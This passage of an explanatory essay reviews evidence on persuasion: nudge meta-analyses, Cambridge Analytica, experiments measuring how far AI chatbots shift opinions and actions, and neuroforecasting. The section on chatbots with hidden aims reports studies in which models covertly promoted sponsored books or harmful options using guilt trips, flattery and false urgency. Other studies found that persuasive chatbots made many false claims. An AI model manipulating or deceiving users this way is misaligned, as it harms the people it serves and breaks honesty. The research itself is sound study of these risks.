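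Two letters to the same journal corrected for publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged the results of many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some of the models estimate how likely a result is to be published if it is not statistically significant. Others test whether small, imprecise studies report bigger effects than large ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they happened to find large effects. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections.

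| Treatment of the same data | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, filling in apparently missing studies | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, only studies large enough to be informative | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, modelling the chance of publication | −0.01 |

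The letter whose title begins "No evidence for nudging" is easy to misread. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, which defends the letter, explains that the overall result is undecided, because the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as they fit a real one. The evidence against an average effect was much stronger for nudges about money and for nudges that only provide information.

Some nudges could work well even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread of true effects. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, a model that centres the bell near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The same data could come from a lopsided spread, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The data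 alone cannot show which explanation is right. Replication Index's preferred method, which uses only the positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

Replication Index also shows that a single figure can mislead. The largest effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their main course whatever its size, so the amount eaten hardly varied among people served the same portion, and dividing by that small variation made the effect look enormous. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

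A minister about to introduce an untested nudge should care about the average effect, while someone who can test many nudges and keep the best should care about the spread. According to Replication Index, the model of Maier and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 around its average of 0.04. If true effects do follow a bell curve, about one nudge in ten has an effect above 0.43, and nearly half do some harm. Theory would then be a poor guide to designing any single nudge but a useful source of nudges to test.

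Government records avoid much of the problem of missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all the trials run by two large American nudge units, including unpublished ones, and analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a group of academic papers.

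Sample size explains much of how this gap could arise. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos reported that a typical academic nudge had 484 participants in its treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in a government trial. An academic study of that size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and would need to observe a difference of about 4.4 points to reach the usual standard of significance. If the true effect were 1.4 points, the result would be significant only if chance made the observed effect about three times as large. In the published version, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often worked face to face, while governments sent letters and emails.

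Some individual studies also changed the averages a lot. Data Colada, a blog that checks research methods, found that removing one paper from the academic group cut its average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. In that paper, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones supposedly tripled the organic share, from 25 to 76 per cent. The researchers had not assigned shoppers to the conditions at random.

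Even the government figure might understate what choice design can do, because the trials left out changes of default, such as automatic enrolment, which Szaszi and colleagues name as an exception to their scepticism. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a finding that matters more for the question of control than the exact average. Nudges work about as well when people know about them, but their success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. A default can bring workers into a pension if they already mean to save, but it may do little to those who need the money this month.

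*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found similar results. It pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and training in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it. Effects differed greatly between interventions, and the researchers could not explain why.

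### Can experts tell what will work?

Before his experiments, Milgram described the procedure to a group of psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to the maximum voltage. Experts have since become better at predicting averages. The government nudges had an effect of 1.4 points. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast that effect in the working paper, the median forecast was 4 points, but the median among people who ran nudges for a living was 1.95.

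Picking the best technique is harder. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, compared 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed the programmes, which all ran at once. Every programme drew on the same population and used the same measure, gym visits, so the results were directly comparable, which is rare in a meta-analysis.

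About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits while they lasted, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The most successful one gave members a tiny bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges, including academics and professionals in behavioural science, to forecast the results, but their forecasts did not identify the best programmes. The winner's lead may partly be due to luck, as is usually true of the best of 54 results.

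Scientists had expected all these programmes to work, so the judges had to choose among good candidates. They might have done better if the list had included some terrible ideas. But political professionals, whose job is to pick persuasive messages, also predict poorly. In *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), Broockman and colleagues first measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues in experiments with 67,215 Americans. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. After the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate the effects of messages in general, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage, and experience did not help.

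Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, reached a compatible result from campaigns' own archive of 146 experiments, which tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts. Common theories of persuasion predicted these differences only weakly, and a feature that helped in one election might not help in another. Campaigns therefore have to test advertisements to find the better ones, which favours campaigns with more money.

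This evidence weakens the hope that a theory will cut 1,000 candidate messages to the best ten. A theory that only removes the hopeless ones saves less testing. But the evidence doesn't support premise 2 either, because the campaigns used surveys to find better advertisements.

### Personality targeting and Cambridge Analytica

Average effects could be small because different messages suit different people, so a persuader who knew each person's character might do much better. Matz and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested this in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had "liked" to estimate their extraversion and openness to experience. For a beauty retailer, they wrote lively advertisements for extraverts and quiet ones for introverts. Across the campaigns, advertisements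 that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that these were not true randomised experiments. Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the people in the chosen audience who seem most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample, and it may choose different people for each advertisement. Two versions could then sell different amounts because of who saw them rather than because of their content. Matz and colleagues answered that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results. The criticism is still a reason for doubt, because outsiders cannot see how the software chose who saw each advertisement.

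Even if the whole effect is real, it falls far short of controlling individuals. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. If matched and mismatched advertisements reached equal numbers, a gain of around 50 per cent from matching means roughly five extra buyers in every 100,000 women.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became famous for claiming much more. It obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app, made by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, that collected information about quiz takers and their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The firm advertised psychological profiles of American voters, and after the scandal broke in 2018, many people believed it had used these profiles to win the 2016 presidential election for Donald Trump.

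The UK Information Commissioner, who seized the firm's computers, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods mostly relied on widely available techniques. The firm's claim to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults appeared to be an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of its work, and the company said it had not used personality profiles in Trump's campaign. Nobody has published a controlled test of its messages, so there is no good evidence that they changed votes, but a small effect can't be ruled out. It is well established that the firm misused personal data.

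Psychology is least able to supply what Cambridge Analytica was selling, an accurate prediction of how a given person will respond to a given message. Its more useful contributions are ordinary. They include techniques for influencing people, such as an apparent consensus, an instruction from someone in authority or a well-chosen default, and scales that can detect a change of opinion too small for the person to notice. The most important is the randomised experiment with a control group, which can show that a message works even when every expert expected it to fail. Researchers have since instructed chatbots to use several of the techniques and run the same kind of experiment to see whether they help.

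## How far AI moves people through conversation

A chatbot has no access to the brain of the person it is talking to. It receives only what the person types and sometimes a few facts, such as their age or politics. Its training text probably included neuroscience textbooks, so it may know something about brains in general, but according to premise 3, partial knowledge is not enough. Researchers can test this by having chatbots argue with thousands of people and measuring what changes.

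In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a bot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated or has no persuasive conversation. The effect, in points, is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points.

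The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and estimated how much each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the replies, with open models | 2.3 |
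| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest. If the trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest in the study would move people about 3.2 points further. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, probably because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The newer version moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to tell which part of the post-training made the difference.

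The researchers' most successful training method used no theory of persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted shift. This is a behavioural model, like the small networks that imitated players in simple games. With this method, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

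Knowing more about the individual helped little. Some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, and some of the training used nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI. No form of personalisation added as much as one point. This counts against the view that influence depends on detailed knowledge of the target. However, chatbots without a profile could still respond to what people told them, so the comparison does not show that knowing the person is useless.

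The researchers also tested ideas from persuasion theory by randomly giving the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, point out that other people agreed, imitate parliamentary debate, or choose freely among all the techniques. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instructions. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simplest instructions: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Deep canvassing has worked for human campaigners on doorsteps.

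The instructions to use facts seem to have worked by increasing the number of checkable claims in a conversation, or its *information density*. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested. But they randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations could be responsible. The correlation is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99.

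Facts also seem to have persuaded voters outside Britain. In experiments from the United States, Canada and Poland that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2025, chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

Many of the factual claims that chatbots made in the British experiments were wrong. A language model with access to web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less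 accurate than the older one.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

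The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those initially opposed. About 30 per cent of the claims in them were inaccurate. It is hard to call that honest persuasion, even though in most cases nobody had told the AI to lie.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

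### Against champions and canvassers

None of this shows whether a chatbot is better at persuading people than a skilled person is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

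| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

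The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues, but the AI still beat every human group, moving people about 13 points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

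In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides, first by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in a past conversation. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

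The researchers also limited the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters'. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The slowed AI still averaged more exchanges per conversation (6.4 compared with 4.7), so it was no more persuasive per word than the coached debaters.

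This result is the best evidence about where the AI's advantage comes from. With short messages, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead disappeared. If the AI had won by reading people better and finding the one argument each person could not resist, it should have kept some of its lead, because a well-chosen argument fits into 54 words. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much.

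The limits changed both length and speed, so it is unclear which mattered more. All the models also had instructions to persuade with information, and a different strategy might suit short messages better. The human persuaders were slowed down because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had finished. A campaign office with a good library of answers might do better than the debaters did.

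Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If this last explanation is right, a chatbot that makes 37 claims needs to know less about its listener, which would fit the small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments.

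The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. People also seemed unable to tell when they were being misled, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person thought the persuader had lied.

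The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The effect of a 14-minute conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Researchers have also tested whether chatbots can get people to act, which takes more effort than changing an answer by a few points on a scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. A conversation of about seven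 minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, which ranked quite differently for getting people to sign a petition than for changing their opinions of it. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and working up from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

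Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But they could easily have missed a moderate one, because with only eight strategies a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the strategies' effects on signing were fairly similar. Stronger evidence that the two effects differ comes from who responded. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the chatbots gained extra signatures mostly by getting existing supporters to sign.

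The final experiment in the comparison with experts measured donations of real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

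The stakes were tiny, and canvassers normally work face to face, where smiling or wearing a charity's jacket may matter more than typing fast. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. But the effect does not need to last if someone only wants a single donation or signature.

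### Why an earlier review found no difference

These results seem to conflict with a review from the previous year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*, with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.09. The review therefore found too little evidence to say that either was more persuasive overall.

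But the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular situation. The review's search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, a very weak model by current standards. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message rather than a conversation.

The use of single messages may matter most. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a message written by the same model. A single message also removes the advantage that the later coaching study identified, because a human writing 200 words has time to look up as many facts as a machine. Single texts also performed poorly in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), in which 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions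 and those written by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones. Training a small model on persuasive arguments did make its texts more persuasive than they were before that training (*d* = 0.30).

The human side of the comparison also varied. In one study in the review, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was almost exactly as persuasive as a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. A professional team has time to polish such an advertisement, unlike a debater typing against the clock. The advertisement also takes a minute at most to watch, whereas people have to keep talking to a chatbot for it to persuade them.

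The review and the newer experiments can therefore both be right. Current chatbots seem to beat people at live debate by text, but studies have not established this for every kind of message. One reason for caution is that the large newer experiments on opinions, petitions and donations come from overlapping teams at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, who recruited British participants through the same online platform. Independent groups have yet to repeat the comparison with experts.

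### Chatbots with hidden aims

In most of these experiments, the chatbot argued openly for its position. Manipulation is a better test of what a hostile system could do, and researchers have studied it by giving chatbots aims hidden from the user.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop and let 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Without promotion, about 20 per cent of people would have picked a sponsored book.

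| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Placed high in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| The same without a label, with orders to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

Only 22 per cent of people who talked to the persuading chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. That fell to 15 per cent when the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion. Hiding the persuasion also made it less effective, so a seller would have to choose between influence and secrecy. Warning people did not reliably reduce the effect, though it made them better at spotting which books the chatbot was promoting.

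The choice mattered little to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, more than 60 per cent took the dollar, whichever version of the shop they had used. Steering someone towards a particular unfamiliar novel is much easier than getting them to buy the wrong house. But many commercial choices matter about as little as this one, and a shop makes its money from large numbers of them.

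*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more harmful advice with 233 participants, using imaginary situations for ethical reasons. Each person read about a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, then discussed them with GPT-4o over at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o was meant to help. Another was meant to promote a particular harmful option without revealing that aim. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips, flattery and false urgency.

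People who talked to the version with only a hidden aim switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of purchases and 42 per cent of emotional problems, compared with 60 and 42 per cent for the version with the list of tactics. With the helpful version, people switched to a harmful option in 28 or 36 per cent of purchases (the paper gives both figures) and 13 per cent of emotional problems. Most people found the manipulative versions helpful.

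Both manipulative versions received the participant's personality test scores and instructions to work out the person's beliefs, desires and emotions before replying. Sabour and colleagues therefore tested what a list of named tactics adds to a model that already has these scores and instructions, not whether psychology is useful to a manipulator. The list added little, perhaps because GPT-4o's training data already included such tactics. The study was also small, and the researchers did not check whether the effects lasted.

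In a much larger study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, and it talked with each participant for at least five exchanges. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group instead read information cards slanted in the same direction, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to one-sided information.

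After the conversation, participants stated their view again, then said whether they would commit to an action in principle and decided whether to put money behind it. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. A company that tests a model on British voters could therefore miss its effect on Indian investors.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and found that this did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Some tactics may put people off, and others may work only on certain subjects. The researchers' measure of success also includes changes of mind produced by ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the changes. Safety testers therefore have to judge a model's influence by measuring its effects on people, not by counting the manipulative tactics in its transcripts.

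### What the chatbots knew

Premise 3 is false for influence. Chatbots with no measurements of anyone's brain, and at most partial knowledge of brains in general, affected people's opinions, choices, signatures and small donations. The experiments were randomised, so the kind of people who choose to talk to chatbots cannot explain these effects. A defender of the premise can still argue that the effects are too small or too brief to count as control, or that paid participants are more attentive than voters in a real campaign. But that defender is no longer arguing that influence requires complete knowledge of the brain.

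These systems used knowledge of language, facts (or things that sound like facts) and patterns in human text. Those patterns include a lot of psychology. People write about what frightens them, how they apologise, which excuses they accept and what made them leave a job or a marriage. They also leave records of arguments that worked and many more that failed. A model that learns to predict such text has to pick up some regularities in how people respond to each other, even if they are never stated as a theory in the text.

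For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five language models for everyday information or advice, then classified the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. The models used 35 of the 40 without any instruction to persuade. Their replies also varied by subject, with far more encouragement when the user wrote about mental health. The list is broad and counts logical argument as a technique. Because the users were simulated, the study measures what models write, not how it affects people. The results do suggest that developers don't need to teach models these techniques separately.

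A defender of the prerequisite claim might answer that implicit psychology is knowledge of the brain in another form, since brains produced that text. But if whatever helps to predict people counts as knowledge of the brain, then a chatbot already has some, as does every novelist. The chatbot's knowledge is incomplete, yet it was enough to change people's minds in these experiments.

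## What knowledge of the brain adds

Chatbots changed people's minds without anyone measuring those people's brains, so influence does not require such measurements. Knowledge of the brain might still let someone influence people more strongly or more precisely than conversation can, or without their noticing.

### Hidden messages and hidden weaknesses

Some writers on AI risk suggest that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, might understand the brain well enough to find weaknesses in it, much as a hacker finds flaws in software. It could then use some sight or sound to make people act without giving them a reason. This is conjecture, and nobody has found a picture, sound or sentence that makes an ordinary person carry out a chosen act against their will.

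People who find the idea plausible sometimes point to subliminal messages, which are words or images that appear too briefly or faintly for anyone to notice. The most famous evidence that these messages work is worthless. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed invitations on a New Jersey cinema screen to drink Coca-Cola and eat popcorn, raising Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent and popcorn sales by more than half. He never published his data, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little for it to mean anything.

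In 1991 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues tested commercial self-help tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages. Volunteers listened to a tape for improving memory or one for raising self-esteem, but the researchers had swapped the labels on half the tapes. Neither tape had its advertised effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

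Subliminal messages can have some effect in a laboratory. In 2006 Johan Karremans and two colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea at Dutch students. This made the students more likely to choose that brand over another drink, but only if they were thirsty. Like many nudges, the message helped people towards something they already wanted.

Flashing lights are a better example of an input that gets past a person's judgement. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashes about 12 times a second, and nearly 700 Japanese viewers, mostly children, went to hospital, many of them with seizures. They could not have decided to resist. But nobody could use a seizure to make someone open a door or cast a vote, and most of the millions who watched the episode were unharmed.

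Artificial neural networks provide a better argument for the conjecture than subliminal advertising does. In 2013, researchers reported that very slight changes to an image's pixels could make a network mistake one object for another. Such networks had done well on ordinary pictures, and the flaw appeared only when somebody used a computer to search for it. Advertisers and preachers have tried out ways to influence people for centuries, but they could not search through millions of candidate images with a computer. Their failure to find a weakness of this kind in people is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Researchers have since begun to run such searches, with modest results so far.

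### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

The most practical use of brain science in persuasion is measurement. In *neuroforecasting*, researchers use brain recordings from a small group to predict how a larger population will respond. Volunteers view messages during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. For each message, researchers average the activity in a chosen brain region across the volunteers, then check whether the messages that produced more activity also did better with the public.

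An early example is *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success*, in which 50 smokers looked at anti-smoking messages in a scanner. The researchers compared the smokers' brain activity with the response to the same messages in a campaign of 400,000 emails. Brain activity and the smokers' own ratings together accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variation in the messages' success. The brain data helped predict success only for messages that made strong negative arguments against smoking, not for similarly composed neutral images.

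It seems odd that the brains of a few dozen people could predict a market better than the same people's choices do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation based on a simple formula. The value *U* that person *i* places on option *o* has two parts:

U(i, o) = V(a, o) + V(i, o)

The first part, V(a, o), is a reaction that most people share. The second, V(i, o), is particular to that person. A student watching an appeal for a documentary might feel the same excitement as everyone else, then remember that the rent is due. If researchers average the choices of a large random sample, the personal parts tend to cancel out, but they do not in a small sample or in one made up entirely of students worried about rent. A measurement that picked up mainly the shared part would avoid this problem.

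Genevsky and colleagues looked for the shared part in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. They used recordings from two earlier experiments, one on crowdfunding appeals and the other on online videos, to predict the choices of people on the internet. This table gives the share of the variation in those choices that each kind of data explained.

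| Data from the laboratory | Crowdfunding (37 people scanned, 2,956 online) | Videos (40 people scanned, 992 online) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Brain activity only | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| Both | 31.1% | 22.7% |

The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because each experiment had only a few dozen appeals or videos to predict, and with so few, adding any measurement will seem to improve the fit. A standard correction for this lowers the combined figures to about 25 and 14 per cent. The volunteers' choices in the laboratory predicted the online choices less well when the online group differed from them in characteristics such as age or income, but activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted the online choices about equally well either way. The formula implies this result if the nucleus accumbens reflects the shared part.

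A single study can overstate how well a method works, so the pooled evidence matters more. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants and 739 messages. The messages ranged from health campaigns to film trailers, and the measures of public success included clicks, donations and views. More effective messages tended to produce more activity in regions that respond to reward and in regions used to understand what others think and feel. *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) gives the study's estimate of the effect in large audiences as a Cohen's *d* of 0.22. By the usual conversion, that is a correlation of about 0.11, which would account for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in success.

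This is far less than in the studies of smokers and crowdfunding. Combining videos with text, and clicks with donations, adds noise that probably hides stronger links in particular fields. Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects. The *d* of 0.22 does not measure what scans add to ordinary questionnaires. Scholz and colleagues found that activity in the regions for thinking about other people still predicted the messages' success with the public after they accounted for what the scanned participants said about the messages. Brain data therefore add something to self-report, but probably not much on average. The finding is correlational, and most of the participants came from rich Western countries.

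These methods are better at predicting crowds than individuals. In the experiments that Genevsky and colleagues analysed, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted what each scanned person would choose but not what the internet groups chose. Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that in the pooled study, activity in regions linked to emotion was associated with success in large audiences but did not predict the effect on the people in the scanner. Neuroforecasting could help a campaign choose an advertisement, but would be of little use to a fraudster trying to predict what a particular guard will do.

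Campaigns can often do without it too, because, like the newsletter editor, they can send both versions of a message to real people and see which works better. Someone still has to make the message first, but a scanner can then help those who cannot run that test, such as a film studio that has not released its trailer. Researchers who study terrorist propaganda are in the same position, since they cannot publish the videos to see who joins. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* (2024) uses brain responses to predict how persuasive people will find ISIS videos, beyond what other measures of the viewers predict.

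### Images that drive chosen neurons

Designing a message or image to produce a particular response in the brain is more ambitious. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes how researchers do this with images. They show natural images to an animal, record from its neurons, and train an artificial neural network to predict the recordings from the images. They then use the network to generate an image that should produce the strongest response, and show it to the animal to check whether the neurons respond as predicted.

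In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this with macaque monkeys, recording from V4, a mid-level area of the visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the data, describes three monkeys and 640 natural-looking grey images, each showing an object such as a boat, a chair or a face against an unrelated background. The predictive models used the internal activity of AlexNet, a network other researchers had built to recognise objects in photographs. The new images, which were patterns rather than pictures of things, pushed chosen sites in V4 beyond their natural levels of activity. With other images, the team could control the activity of whole populations of neurons more independently than anyone had before, though Bashivan and colleagues describe the method as "not yet perfect".

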